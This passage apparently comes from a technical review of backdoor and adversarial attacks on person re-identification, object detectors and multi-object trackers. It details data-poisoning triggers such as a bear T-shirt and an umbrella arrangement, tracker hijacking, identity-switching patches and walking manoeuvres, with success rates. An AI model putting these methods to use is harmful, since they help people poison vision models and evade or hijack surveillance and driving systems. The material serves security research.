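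The evidence for evasion is weaker, because the normal models were already bad at recognising the volunteers. The normal AGW model finds the right person for nearly 99% of the ordinary Market-1501 test pictures but only 15.3% of the pictures with a real bag. The backdoored model's figure is 6.4%, so the backdoor explains little of the failure. Swin is a better test because its normal model finds the right person 61.2% of the time and its backdoored model only 7.5%.

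Sun and colleagues report no similar control for impersonation, so it is unclear how often a normal model puts the target in the top ten when someone carries the bag. If the target's gallery pictures also showed a purple bag, the colour alone could explain some of the matches.

To get around the normal models' weakness, the researchers also trained Swin and PCB on ClonedPerson, a dataset of computer-generated people, and tested them on 50 virtual characters with a virtual purple bag. The normal models found the right person for about 90% of queries. The backdoored models put the target in the top ten 56.0% of the time for Swin and 66.4% for PCB, but they also kept the right person there for 86.3% and 86.8% of queries. The bag therefore often caused impersonation but produced almost no evasion. BoT behaved similarly on MSMT17.

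A partial shift in the embedding could explain this. If a trigger moved Anna's embedding only halfway to Ben's, to (3, 1), it would be 2 away from both Anna and Ben and 4 away from Carla. Anna and Ben would tie for first in the ranking, so the attack would count as a success. But software that accepts only matches within the threshold of 1 would report no match.

The attack's effect on clean images varies greatly by dataset. On Market-1501, rank-10 accuracy drops by less than three percentage points for every model. On MSMT17, it drops from 72.4% to 52.6% for HRNet-18 and from 84.2% to 67.3% for AGW. A buyer who compared the model with a normal one would notice drops this large.

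Hats and shoes also worked as painted triggers, with success rates of 91.2% and 94.4% on PCB, but the physical test used only the bag. An ordinary object arouses little suspicion, but any passer-by with a similar purple bag might set off the backdoor. Unlike DT-IBA's code, the bag contains no information about the target, so the attacker can't use it to choose a new person each time.

### Vehicles and other recent work

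Neither paper tests vehicle re-ID, and their results may not carry over. Two cars of the same model and colour can differ only in a dent, a sticker or items on the dashboard, so a vehicle model has to rely on small details, which might make a small sticker an effective trigger. An attacker would have to train DT-IBA's hashing network on vehicles, and would need a new way to place DiffPhysBA's trigger, since cars lack the body parts, such as the shoulder and wrist, used to position it.

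Other recent security research on person re-ID concerns adversarial perturbations. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) develops perturbations that transfer between re-ID models. *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to resist such attacks. The defence has to work for people who weren't in the training set, so the open-set problem complicates defence as well as attack.

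### What a false embedding could do inside a tracker

Many multi-object trackers use re-ID to recognise a person who reappears after walking behind something. Neither paper puts a backdoored model into such a tracker, so what follows is inference from how these trackers work.

While a person is visible, their box in one frame usually overlaps their box in the next, so a tracker that relies mainly on position can follow them even if their embedding is wrong. The embedding matters most after an occlusion. If Anna spends three seconds behind a parked van, the tracker can no longer predict her position well, so it compares her new embedding with those of recently lost tracks.

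The result would depend on whether she carried the trigger before the occlusion, after it, or both:

| Before the van | After the van | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | No trigger | Anna keeps her track |
| Trigger | Trigger | Anna probably keeps her track, because the trigger shifts both embeddings in the same way |
| No trigger | Trigger | Anna gets a new track, or takes over the target's track |
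| Trigger | No trigger | Anna gets a new track |

Always wearing the bag could therefore be a poor way to escape a tracker on a single camera. It would be more useful against a gallery of older pictures taken without the bag. The system might also confuse two people who both wore the bag, since the backdoor would move both embeddings towards the same target.

For Anna to take over Ben's track, it would have to be among the recently lost tracks. A tracker also has to pick a single match, usually within a distance limit, so an attack that only gets Ben into the top ten might not be enough. The published success rates could therefore overstate how often impersonation would work in tracking.

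Only a few triggered frames might be needed if the tracker stores a running average of each person's appearance. Suppose it updates the average in every frame with

$$e_{\text{new}}=0.9\,e_{\text{old}}+0.1\,e_{\text{frame}}.$$

Anna's stored embedding starts at (1, 1), and the trigger moves her embedding in each frame to Ben's position, (5, 1). After $n$ triggered frames, the average has moved by $4(1-0.9^n)$. The shift is 0.4 after one frame, 0.76 after two and 1.08 after three, which is past the threshold of 1. If Anna then dropped the bag behind the van, the tracker would not recognise her when she came out.

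The same average would recover if she dropped the bag in plain view. As long as the tracker kept following her by position, each clean frame would move the stored embedding back towards (1, 1), and one would be enough to bring it back within the threshold. The timing of the trigger relative to the occlusion could therefore matter more than the number of triggered frames.

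## Backdoored object detectors tested on video footage

An object detector processes each frame of a video separately, so a backdoor has to work again in every frame. If the detector recognises the trigger in frame 100 but not in frame 101, a person hidden by the backdoor is missing from the first frame's detections but reappears in the next. On filmed video, published attacks succeed in between a third and nearly all of the footage.

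Most of these attacks make the detector miss a person. The attacker deletes the person's box from the training labels wherever the trigger is present, so the detector learns to treat that person as background.

### Why a trigger flickers

A detector gives each candidate box a confidence score and reports the boxes that score above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a trigger on someone's shirt lowers their score from 0.9 to 0.1 when the trigger is clearly visible. As the person walks and the shirt creases, their score in five successive frames might be 0.1, 0.3, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.6. The detector reports the person in the third and fifth frames, although the shirt is in view throughout.

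A logo that is 250 pixels wide at two metres is 50 pixels wide at ten metres. Many detectors also shrink the picture before processing it. Reducing a frame from 1,920 to 416 pixels across shrinks the near logo to about 54 pixels and the distant one to about 11. A flat logo also looks half as wide when its wearer turns 60 degrees away from the camera, and a swinging arm can cover part of it for several frames.

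*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) measured several of these effects and compared an ordinary backdoor with one trained on distorted triggers. The table shows how often each backdoor hid a person. The blur tests used photographs with a pasted trigger, and the others used computer-generated scenes.

| Condition | Ordinary backdoor (%) | Trained on distorted triggers (%) |
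|---|---|---|
| 2 metres away | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| 12 metres away | 12.5 | 79.2 |
| Facing the camera | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Turned by 60 degrees | 4.2 | 29.2 |
| Dim light | 4.2 | 87.5 |
| Medium light | 79.2 | 95.8 |
| Very bright light | 8.3 | 58.3 |
| Slight motion blur | 78.6 | 82.7 |
| Heavy motion blur | 21.2 | 34.1 |

The figures for the computer-generated scenes are all multiples of 1/24, so each was probably measured on just 24 images. Even with so few images, the drops are far too large to be noise.

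*BadDet+* (2026) cites *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which showed on traffic signs that backdoors planted with synthetic triggers transfer poorly to the physical world. A test on still images can miss this problem if the trigger has the same size and sharpness in every picture. The 2024 paper also developed a stronger attack, and its real-world footage shows a detector misidentifying stop signs as 110 km/h signs.

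### A T-shirt in 19 videos

In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, bought online for about $3.50, as a trigger. They added roughly 500 photographs to the training data, about 3% of the total, and left the wearer of the blue shirt unlabelled. They still labelled people in black or yellow shirts with the same bear, so the detector had to learn the combination of colour and logo.

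They then filmed 19 videos at 60 frames per second, about 11,800 frames. The attack succeeds in a frame if no predicted box overlaps the wearer by at least 0.5. A badly placed box therefore counts as a success for the attack, even though it gives a tracker some information about where the person is.

Their first version hid the wearer from YOLOv3, a widely used detector, in an average of 85.9% of frames per video, ranging from 58.2% in a crowded outdoor scene to 100% in others. Adding 50 training pictures taken in poor light or at long range raised the average to 97.9% and the crowded scene to 100%. Much of the flicker evidently came from conditions that the first training set had not covered.

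When the wearer turned around and the bear was out of sight, the detectors found the person again, as they should have, since half the trigger was missing. The published scores seem to leave such frames out, although a tracker would receive them too. In one video, the camera moved from behind the wearer to the front, and all three detectors tested still scored between 99.8% and 100%. In another, people walked away from the camera and the detectors found all of them, but Ma and colleagues marked the result "not applicable" instead of 0%.

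The attack's success also depends on the type of detector. YOLOv3 predicts boxes in one step, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them. With the same poisoned data, the attack on Faster R-CNN succeeded in only 14.3% of frames on average. Ma and colleagues explain that an unlabelled wearer counts as background, and that Faster R-CNN trains on only a random sample of background regions, which rarely includes the wearer. They raised the rate to 94.0% by taking control of the training, which let them force the wearer's region into the sample and add a loss that made the region's features resemble those of a plain grey block.

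### Scaling the trigger with the person

To account for distance, Qian and colleagues changed how the attacker poisons the data. In each training photograph, the attacker scales the trigger, a picture of a face, to the size of the person's box, so the trigger is smaller on people farther away. The attacker also sets the person's label to "background".

Attack success on still photographs was measured by counting the boxes that disappeared. With 10% of the people in the training data poisoned, the scaled trigger hid 85.9% of its targets. Triggers with a fixed width between 20 and 120 pixels hid 31% to 50%.

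Scaling doesn't help with blur or glare, so Qian and colleagues added a second stage of training, which requires control of the training procedure. It alternates between two steps:

1. Find a distortion of the trigger that makes the backdoor fail, so that the detector sees the person again.
2. Train the detector to miss the person despite that distortion.

This resembles adversarial training, which normally makes a model more reliable, but here it makes the backdoor more reliable.

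The physical test used a T-shirt printed with the face and nine videos filmed with a smartphone. The table gives the lowest and highest share of missed detections in each group of three videos.

| Footage | Normal detector (%) | Ordinary backdoor (%) | Qian and colleagues' backdoor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor corridor | 1.4–5.0 | 7.0–21.8 | 40.9–69.0 |
| Rooftop, sunny | 0.6–3.7 | 3.5–5.3 | 35.9–62.6 |
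| Rooftop, rainy | 0.6–2.6 | 4.4–6.1 | 61.4–78.1 |

Qian and colleagues call these figures the percentage of misdetection but don't define the unit, which is probably the frame. The average is much higher than for an ordinary backdoor but still only about 60%, so in a typical video the detector would still detect the wearer in about two frames out of five.

In the sunny rooftop videos, the ordinary backdoor was barely more effective than having no backdoor at all.

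Qian and colleagues found that the attack worked better at short range and when the wearer faced the camera. Distance and angle change gradually as someone walks, so the failures probably occurred in consecutive frames, but the paper doesn't show when they happened.

### A spatial relation as the trigger

In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the position of one object relative to another as the trigger, rather than a pattern or colour. Their main example is a person holding an umbrella overhead. Any person and any umbrella can set off the backdoor if their bounding boxes are in the right arrangement.

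The attacker begins by choosing a pair of object classes that often occur together. For a target class $C_s$, such as "person", each possible partner $C_r$ gets the score

$$J(C_r)=\frac{N_{\mathrm{IoU}>0}(C_s,C_r)}{N_{\mathrm{total}}(C_s,C_r)}+\overline{\mathrm{IoU}}(C_s,C_r).$$

The first term is the share of samples in which the two objects' boxes overlap, and the second is their average overlap. If umbrellas overlap people in 60% of samples, with an average overlap of 0.1, the umbrella's score is 0.7. The attacker then looks through the pictures for a common arrangement of the two objects.

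The next step is to express that arrangement as conditions on the boxes. With $p$ for the person's box, $u$ for the umbrella's, and vertical positions measured from the top of the picture, the conditions amount to

$$u_{\text{top}}<p_{\text{top}}<u_{\text{bottom}},\qquad u_{\text{left}}<p_{\text{left}},\qquad p_{\text{right}}<u_{\text{right}}.$$

The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the umbrella's box must extend past the person's on both sides. Suppose the umbrella spans pixels 100 to 220 horizontally and 50 to 100 vertically, while the person spans 130 to 190 horizontally and begins at 80 vertically. These positions meet all the conditions. If the umbrella then moves 35 pixels to the left, its right edge is at 185, which leaves 5 pixels of the person uncovered and deactivates the trigger.

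The attacker changes only labels, without altering or adding any pictures. A short program searches the existing labels of COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, for every pair that meets the conditions. It found 3,645 pairs in 1,779 of the 118,287 training pictures, or 1.5% of them. The attacker then changes the labels of only those pairs, for example by renaming the person "stop sign" or deleting the person's box. Someone who only labels data for a company could do this, and the victim then trains the detector as usual.

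However, the attacker depends on what the dataset happens to contain. The success rate levelled off only when at least 0.9% of the pictures were poisoned, so a rare arrangement would make a poor trigger.

The detector has to use both the person and the umbrella to learn the backdoor. YOLOv3 makes predictions on grids with cells of different sizes. On the 40 by 40 grid, the score for "stop sign" rose at the person under the umbrella and stayed low at two other people. The 80 by 80 grid didn't respond this way. Zhao, Lang and colleagues suggest that each of its cells covers too little of the picture to include both the person and the umbrella.

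### CIS-BA on video

The researchers filmed nine videos at 60 frames per second, about 17,000 frames in total. In videos 1 to 6, the umbrella stays in the right position while the light, distance or angle changes. In videos 7 to 9, it moves in and out of position, and the frame counts below include only frames that meet the conditions. The success rate is the share of those frames in which the detector classifies the person as a stop sign or fails to detect them.

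| Video | Frames | Conditions | YOLOv3, stop sign (%) | YOLOv3, disappears (%) | YOLOv8, stop sign (%) | YOLOv8, disappears (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,920 | Indoors, 1–11 m, turning up to 90° | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 660 | Backlit corridor, 4–12 m | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 3 | 720 | Strong sun, 3–9 m, turning | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 660 | Shade and sun, 4–8 m | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
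| 5 | 1,140 | Full turn at 5.5 m | 99.9 | 100.0 | 95.7 | 96.5 |
| 6 | 780 | Indoors, 1–17 m | 98.7 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 96.4 |
| 7 | 3,732 | Umbrella moves | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 97.1 |
| 8 | 1,201 | Umbrella moves, different person | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.1 | 98.8 |
| 9 | 2,988 | Umbrella moves, different umbrella | 95.7 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 91.9 |

Video 5 shows the umbrella's main advantage over a printed shirt, which is that it stays visible from behind, while a shirt's logo disappears when the wearer turns around. The attack also works at 17 metres.

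Zhao, Lang and colleagues give no scores for a normal detector on these videos. This makes the disappearance results harder to interpret, because an umbrella can hide a person's head and may cause some missed detections without a backdoor. The omission hardly matters for the stop-sign results, since a normal detector would rarely make the stop-sign mistake.

They also attacked the person and the umbrella together on YOLOv3, counting a frame as a success only if the attack affected both objects as intended.

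| Video | Frames | Person becomes stop sign, umbrella becomes boat (%) | Person becomes stop sign, umbrella disappears (%) | Both disappear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3,732 | 99.97 | 98.37 | 98.15 |
| 8 | 1,201 | 100.00 | 98.67 | 94.84 |
| 9 | 2,988 | 100.00 | 96.29 | 93.24 |
| Average | | 99.99 | 97.78 | 95.41 |

Making a detector miss an object is harder than making it mislabel one, because the detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and the backdoor has to suppress all of them.

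The backdoor also sometimes activates in frames that don't meet the conditions. In such frames from videos 7 to 9, the average rate of false activation was between 0.5% and 3.9%, depending on the detector and attack. The highest single rate was 11.0%, for YOLOv8 in video 9.

Most of the unusual results come from video 9, where the failures and false triggers occurred when the umbrella was close to breaking or meeting one of the conditions. An umbrella moves only slightly in a sixtieth of a second, so these frames were probably consecutive. With YOLOv3, the person failed to disappear in 7% of the frames, or about 209. If those frames were all consecutive, the person would stay visible to the detector for three and a half seconds. The paper doesn't report how long any run of these frames lasted.

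Zhao, Lang and colleagues point out that a larger umbrella would leave more room for error. In *Phantom*, Huo, Ran and colleagues (2026) also use interactions between objects as triggers. Their attack interferes with non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector discards overlapping boxes for the same object, and they report that it works in physical scenes.

### A mug seen from many angles

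In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) return to a visible object as the trigger. They say that for a practical attack, the trigger should be a recognisable object that a camera can easily capture, and it should work at different sizes, from different angles and anywhere in the picture.

Their early experiments show why these requirements are hard to meet. They trained DETR, a transformer-based detector, with a 50-pixel patch in the top left corner of the image. The attack succeeded 87% of the time at that size, about 70% when they enlarged the patch to 100 pixels, and less than 10% when they shrank it to 10 pixels. Position mattered even more than size. In similar tests with patches of 10 to 40 pixels, the attack succeeded about 4% of the time on average across 144 positions in the image.

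DETOUR uses a mug photographed from many angles as its trigger. During training, the attacker pastes it into pictures at random sizes and positions, so the detector can't rely on any one view or place. The attacker controls the training and poisons 30% of the data to make the detector mislabel objects, or 70% to make it miss them.

Liu and colleagues compared DETOUR with a BadNets patch in a fixed position, averaging over six attack goals. With a 50-pixel trigger in the top left corner, both attacks succeeded about 94% of the time. Averaged over trigger positions across the whole picture, DETOUR succeeded 91.4% of the time and BadNets 20.5%.

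The paper's tests involve no filmed scenes, despite its emphasis on practical use. Liu and colleagues photographed a real mug but pasted it digitally into still pictures from COCO. The main comparison also covers only two trigger sizes, 50 and 70 pixels. A mug's apparent size changes by the same ratio when it moves from 1 metre away to 1.4 metres, a much smaller range than in the videos of Ma, Qian or Zhao and their colleagues. The tests include no motion blur or changing light, and they can't show whether the detector would fail in consecutive frames.

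It is also unclear how attack success is measured, because one appendix defines the rate as a share of objects and another as a share of pictures. If a picture has five cars and the attack makes the detector label one of them a "person", the success rate is 20% by the first definition and 100% by the second. For disappearance attacks, however, the second definition counts a picture as a success only if the detector misses every object the attacker wanted to hide.

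### Scattered failures and runs

None of these studies counts a whole video as a success or failure, and none publishes frame-by-frame results. In a ten-second video of 600 frames, an attack that succeeds 95% of the time fails in 30 frames. Those frames could be consecutive, so that the person is detected for half a second, or spread out, so that the person is detected in one frame out of every twenty.

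A tracker that uses the detector's output could respond very differently to these two patterns, depending on how it starts new tracks and how long it keeps old ones. A frame-level success rate alone therefore can't show whether the tracker would lose the person.

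## From false detections to broken tracks in multi-object tracking

A multi-object tracker can discard objects that its detector reports for only a frame or two, and it keeps the tracks of objects that vanish for a second. A backdoor that causes detection errors may therefore leave the final tracks unchanged. But a few misplaced boxes can cause tracking errors that last long after the trigger has gone.

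Most of the evidence comes from test-time attacks on cleanly trained models rather than from backdoors. The attackers alter the video, print a patch or walk in an unusual way. The results are still useful because a tracker applies the same rules to a wrong box whatever caused it. Backdoor research on complete trackers has only just begun, and the main example is *Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi-object tracking via suppressed feature learning* (Zhang and Lang, 2026).

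### How boxes become tracks

A track records an object's identity number, position, size and velocity. For each new frame, a typical tracker works through five steps:

1. **Prediction.** A Kalman filter estimates where each object should be now, assuming that it kept moving at the same velocity.
2. **Matching.** The software pairs predictions with new boxes so that the total mismatch is as low as possible.
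3. **Correction.** For each matched pair, the filter moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction to the detected box, and adjusts the velocity in the same direction.
4. **Confirmation.** A box that matches no track may be a new object or a false alarm. Many trackers wait for several detections in a row before they start a track.
5. **Deletion.** A track that matches no box stays in memory for a set number of frames, in case the object comes back.

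A tracker such as FairMOT weighs position against appearance. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers*, give its mismatch as

$$d=\lambda\, d_{\text{box}}+(1-\lambda)\, d_{\text{feat}},$$

where $d_{\text{box}}$ measures the distance between the predicted and detected boxes, $d_{\text{feat}}$ compares the stored embedding with the new one, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

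Trackers vary in their settings for confirming and deleting tracks. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses 6 detections to start a track and 60 missed frames to delete one, the values recommended for a camera running at 30 frames per second. Lin and colleagues give 30 missed frames as a typical limit for pedestrian trackers. In the trackers they describe, an unmatched box starts a new track immediately.

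### How long a trigger has to hide someone

Suppose a backdoor hides a person in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the other frames, and the tracker deletes a track after $k$ misses in a row. Let $E_k$ be the average wait. A run of $k$ misses begins with a run of $k-1$, which takes $E_{k-1}$ frames on average. One more frame either completes the run or, with probability $1-p$, sends the count back to zero. So $E_k=E_{k-1}+1+(1-p)E_k$, which gives

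$$E_k=\frac{1-p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}.$$

The table shows the average wait at 30 frames per second.

| Share of frames in which the backdoor works | Deletion after 30 misses | Deletion after 60 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,034 frames (2.2 minutes) | 3.3 million frames (30 hours) |
| 90% | 226 frames (7.5 seconds) | 5,555 frames (3.1 minutes) |
| 95% | 73 frames (2.4 seconds) | 414 frames (14 seconds) |
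| 98% | 42 frames (1.4 seconds) | 118 frames (3.9 seconds) |
| 99% | 35 frames (1.2 seconds) | 83 frames (2.8 seconds) |

A person would usually keep their track for as long as they were in view, even if a detector backdoor hid them in 80% of frames. Each detection resets the tracker's count of missed frames, and the Kalman filter predicts the person's position between detections.

Jia and colleagues calculated in 2019 that an attack that only hides an object needs a success rate above 98% (59 frames out of 60) to affect their tracker, and wrote that no published attack came close to that rate.

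The threshold holds only if the failures are evenly spaced. Take three backdoors that each work in 80% of frames, with deletion after 30 misses:

- If the detector finds the person in every fifth frame, it never misses more than four in a row, and the track survives indefinitely.
- If the failures are independent, deletion takes about 4,000 frames.
- If the backdoor works for 120 frames and then fails for 30, the tracker deletes the track 30 frames after the backdoor starts working.

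Real failures are probably closest to the third case, because distance, angle and light change gradually. When the trigger stops working, the detector finds the person again, and the tracker assigns them a new ID.

Some detector backdoors have also passed the threshold that seemed unattainable in 2019. CIS-BA, the umbrella attack, hid a person from YOLOv3 in at least 99.8% of the relevant frames in five of its nine videos. At that rate, even a tracker that waited two seconds (120 frames at 60 frames per second) before dropping an undetected person would delete the track after about 2.3 seconds on average. In the worst video the rate was 93.0%, for which the formula gives an average of 24 minutes. The true figure could be far lower, because the frames where the attack failed seem to have come in runs.

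The confirmation rule helps an attacker who carries the trigger from the start. If the backdoor works in 80% of frames, the detector finds the person in the other 20%, and six such detections in a row take about 19,500 frames, or 11 minutes, to occur. The same backdoor would take 30 hours to remove an existing track under the 60-frame rule. However, the attacker is worse off if the backdoor's failures come in runs, because six clear frames in a row are enough to start a track. A tracker that starts a track immediately from every unmatched box doesn't give the attacker this protection.

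### When the error outlasts the trigger

A missed detection leaves the Kalman filter's velocity estimate as it was. A displaced box changes it.

In a made-up one-dimensional example, a person's box is 40 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels to the right per frame. The tracker accepts a match if the detected and predicted boxes overlap by at least 0.3. After each match, the filter corrects the position by 60% of the difference between prediction and detection, and the velocity by 30%. In frames 1 and 2, an attacker replaces the true box with one 16 pixels to the left of the prediction.

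| Frame | True centre | Predicted centre | Detected centre | Overlap of prediction and detection | Match? | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 104.0 | 88.0 | 0.43 | Yes | −0.8 |
| 2 | 108 | 93.6 | 77.6 | 0.43 | Yes | −5.6 |
| 3 | 112 | 78.4 | 112.0 | 0.09 | No | −5.6 |
| 4 | 116 | 72.8 | 116.0 | 0.00 | No | −5.6 |

The detector works normally from frame 3, but the old track is moving left and no longer matches the person. With Jia and colleagues' settings, the person has no track until frame 8. The old track stays in memory for 60 frames and drifts 336 pixels from where the attack left it.

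If the attacker had stopped after frame 1, the prediction for frame 2 would still have overlapped the true box by 0.47. The tracker would have matched them and recovered.

Jia and colleagues call this tracker hijacking. Their attacker puts an adversarial patch on the back of a car. The patch must erase the car's true box and create a false one of similar shape beside it. The attacker's software places the false box at the position with the largest mismatch that the tracker will still accept.

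They tested the attack on 20 driving clips, ten with a parked car that seems to move into the road and ten with a car ahead that seems to leave it. An attack succeeded if the car's true box no longer matched any existing track once the attack had stopped. Success took two to three attacked frames on average. With three attacked frames, the success rate was nearly 100%, compared with at most 25% for a patch that only hid the car. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the filter gave to new detections.

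The tracking errors last longer than the attack. The tracker can keep a phantom car in the road for two seconds, long enough to cause an emergency stop, or lose a real car for a fifth of a second. However, Jia and colleagues selected the clips by hand and altered the video digitally. According to Wang and colleagues, later work questioned whether one physical patch could reliably erase one box and create another at the same time.

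To explain the 25%, Jia and colleagues note that if the camera car turns while the other car is hidden, the prediction can end up in the wrong place without any false box. A pedestrian could cause the same error on purpose. If the person in the example turned back at the moment the trigger hid them, the gap between them and their predicted position would grow by 8 pixels per frame. By the third frame, the overlap would be 0.25, too low for a match. Two missed detections would then have the same effect as 60, at least in a tracker that ignored appearance.

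### Switching identities in a crowd

A tracker can draw a box around everyone and still get their identities wrong. Two standard scores treat this error very differently. Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) counts errors in individual frames:

$$\text{MOTA}=1-\frac{\text{misses}+\text{false boxes}+\text{identity switches}}{\text{true boxes}}.$$

IDF1 measures how consistently a tracker gives each person the same ID number. If a tracker follows one person perfectly for 1,000 frames but changes their number halfway through, MOTA is 99.9% and IDF1 is 50%. An attack that causes such a change would be easy to miss if judged by MOTA alone.

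Lin and colleagues designed Tracklet-Switch to cause such errors when two pedestrians cross. They add faint noise to the video, meant to make each person's embedding resemble the other's stored appearance and to shift each detected box towards the position predicted for the other person. The tracker then assigns each person the other's track.

The error can last until the end of the video because the tracker updates each track with the detection it has just matched. Once the tracker has matched track 19 to the wrong person for a few frames, the track's stored appearance and velocity fit that person, and correct detections of them reinforce the mistake.

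The researchers tested the attack on FairMOT and on ByteTrack, which matches detections by position only. They attacked a person for at most 20 frames, and only if another person's box overlapped the target's by more than 0.2. The success rates are calculated per track, not per frame.

| Dataset | Tracker | Hiding the person (%) | Tracker hijacking (%) | Tracklet-Switch (%) | Average frames attacked, Tracklet-Switch |
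|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT17 | FairMOT | 82.8 | 79.2 | 91.0 | 4.7 |
| MOT17 | ByteTrack | 70.4 | 67.5 | 91.1 | 4.2 |
| MOT20 (dense crowds) | FairMOT | 84.0 | 84.0 | 96.5 | 3.9 |
| MOT20 (dense crowds) | ByteTrack | 61.9 | 58.7 | 94.8 | 3.5 |

The average covers only successful attacks, and attacking one frame is rarely enough to switch a track. Against FairMOT, attacking a single frame switched 14.0% of tracks on MOT17 and 19.4% on MOT20. Attacking five frames raised these rates to 63.4% and 75.1%.

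Hiding the person worked in 62% to 84% of cases, although no attack lasted more than 20 frames. This seems to contradict Jia and colleagues, who found that hiding a car for a few frames rarely worked. Crowding probably explains the difference. Each test began when two people overlapped, so a track that had lost its person had another box nearby to match. When the hidden person reappeared, their old track might already have been matched to someone else. A backdoor that hides people may therefore need far fewer triggered frames on a busy pavement than on an empty road.

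Lin and colleagues also tested their attack on FairMOT with parts of it removed. The success rate on MOT20 fell only from 96.5% to 94.0% without the change to the embeddings, but to 84.8% without the shift of the boxes. Position seems to matter more than appearance when people overlap, so a backdoored re-ID model alone might have little effect when people cross paths.

### False people from a printed patch

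Tracklet-Switch requires the attacker to add noise directly to the video file. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a patch that an attacker can print and carry. The detector detects the patch as a person and draws a second box that overlaps the carrier's. In the next frame, the tracker may match the carrier's track to the false box instead of the real one.

Three losses guide the optimisation of the patch. One lowers the detector's confidence in the real person, another keeps the colours smooth enough to print, and the third makes the false box overlap the real one as closely as possible.

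The third loss matters most for identity errors. Long and colleagues measure these errors by dividing the number of identity switches by a maximum that depends on the length of the video and of each attack. In a 600-frame video attacked 30 frames at a time, the maximum is 20, so 16 switches would score 80%. On MOT17, with half of all boxes attacked, PapMOT scored 79.5% against ByteTrack and 46.2% against FairMOT. Without the overlap loss, the scores fell to 7.2% and 5.6%. An earlier patch designed only to fool detectors scored 7.4% and 6.2%, although it also made overall tracking much worse.

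The MOT17 results somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness because the patch was trained partly on MOT17. On driving videos from BDD100K, PapMOT scored 38.8% against ByteTrack and 34.1% against FairMOT.

Long and colleagues then printed patches on 50-centimetre foam boards. In one scene, the tracker gave a pedestrian carrying a board a new identity within 30 frames. In another, it detected a stationary board as a person, then assigned the board's identity to a pedestrian who walked behind it. Plain white, plain black and ordinary photographic boards of the same size had no such effect, so covering people was not enough to cause these errors. The patches worked only between about 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera and mostly within 15 degrees of head-on. The researchers give no success rate for the physical tests.

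Large numbers of false boxes can also overwhelm a tracker. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) attacked only the detectors of four trackers, in simulated driving scenes of 300 frames. With YOLOv3 as the detector, HOTA, a combined score for detection and identity, fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. MOTA fell as low as −773%, which means almost nine errors for every true box.

An attacker can disrupt tracking by fooling only the detector, if the attack adds boxes instead of removing them. But a flood of false boxes is much easier to notice than one missing person, and the tracker can discard some of them. When a single fixed noise pattern covered every frame, the false boxes were mostly "birds" for YOLOv3 and "chairs" for YOLOv4, classes that a driving system often ignores. Filtering by class would help the attacker if a backdoor relabelled a person as a stop sign. A tracker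 that follows only people and vehicles would discard the box, and the result would be the same as a missed detection.

### Changing identity by walking

Wang and colleagues showed that a tracker can confuse two people even when every bounding box is correct. In their attack, a person changes speed so that the tracker assigns that person's identity number to someone else.

Matching is vulnerable because it minimises the total mismatch over all pairs. Suppose the attacker and target have mismatches of 0.7 and 0.2 with their own tracks, and 0.5 and 0.3 with each other's. The target fits their own track better than the attacker's, but the tracker swaps them because the swapped total is lower (0.8 against 0.9).

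An attacker behind the target can create this situation by hurrying up to the target and stopping abruptly. The Kalman filter still predicts fast movement, so the attacker's predicted position lands on the target, while the attacker is now close to the target's predicted position. An attacker in front can wait for the target to pass and then speed up. Software computed each step in the simulations, but in the outdoor tests members of the research team performed these two manoeuvres by feel.

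The table gives the results for a fixed surveillance camera. The figures in brackets show how often, with no attack, the tracker confused two people whose paths crossed.

| Tracker | Compares appearance? | Simulation (%) | Real walkers, similar clothes (%) | Real walkers, different clothes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 100 (0) | 30 (8) | 32.5 (6) |
| ByteTrack | No | 89 (0) | 40 (12) | 30 (8) |
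| OC-SORT | No | 92 (0) | 27.5 (6) | 32.5 (6) |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 93 (0) | 45 (14) | 22.5 (10) |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 74 (0) | 6.5 (4) | 5 (2) |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 84 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The attacker in the simulation knew how SORT worked and planned every path against it, so the other five rows show how well those paths worked against trackers the attacker had not planned for. The simulation also supplied perfect bounding boxes and made both people look the same, which helps explain why human walkers did so much worse.

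Different clothes halved the attack success rate against Deep OC-SORT, but appearance doesn't always help. DeepSORT relies mainly on appearance and uses position only to rule out unlikely matches, yet in real-world tests without any attack, it confused people in different clothes 22.5% to 30% of the time. Such a tracker would presumably also be the most exposed to a backdoored re-ID model. *BankTweak* (2025) points to the same weakness with a test-time attack on the appearance features that a tracker stores for later matching.

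### One network for boxes and embeddings

In a conventional pipeline, the detector and the re-ID model are separate networks, often from different suppliers. FairMOT combines them. As Lin and colleagues describe it, a shared network turns the frame into features, and two branches use them:

- The detection branch produces a heat map whose peaks mark the centres of people, along with the size of each box and a small correction to its centre.
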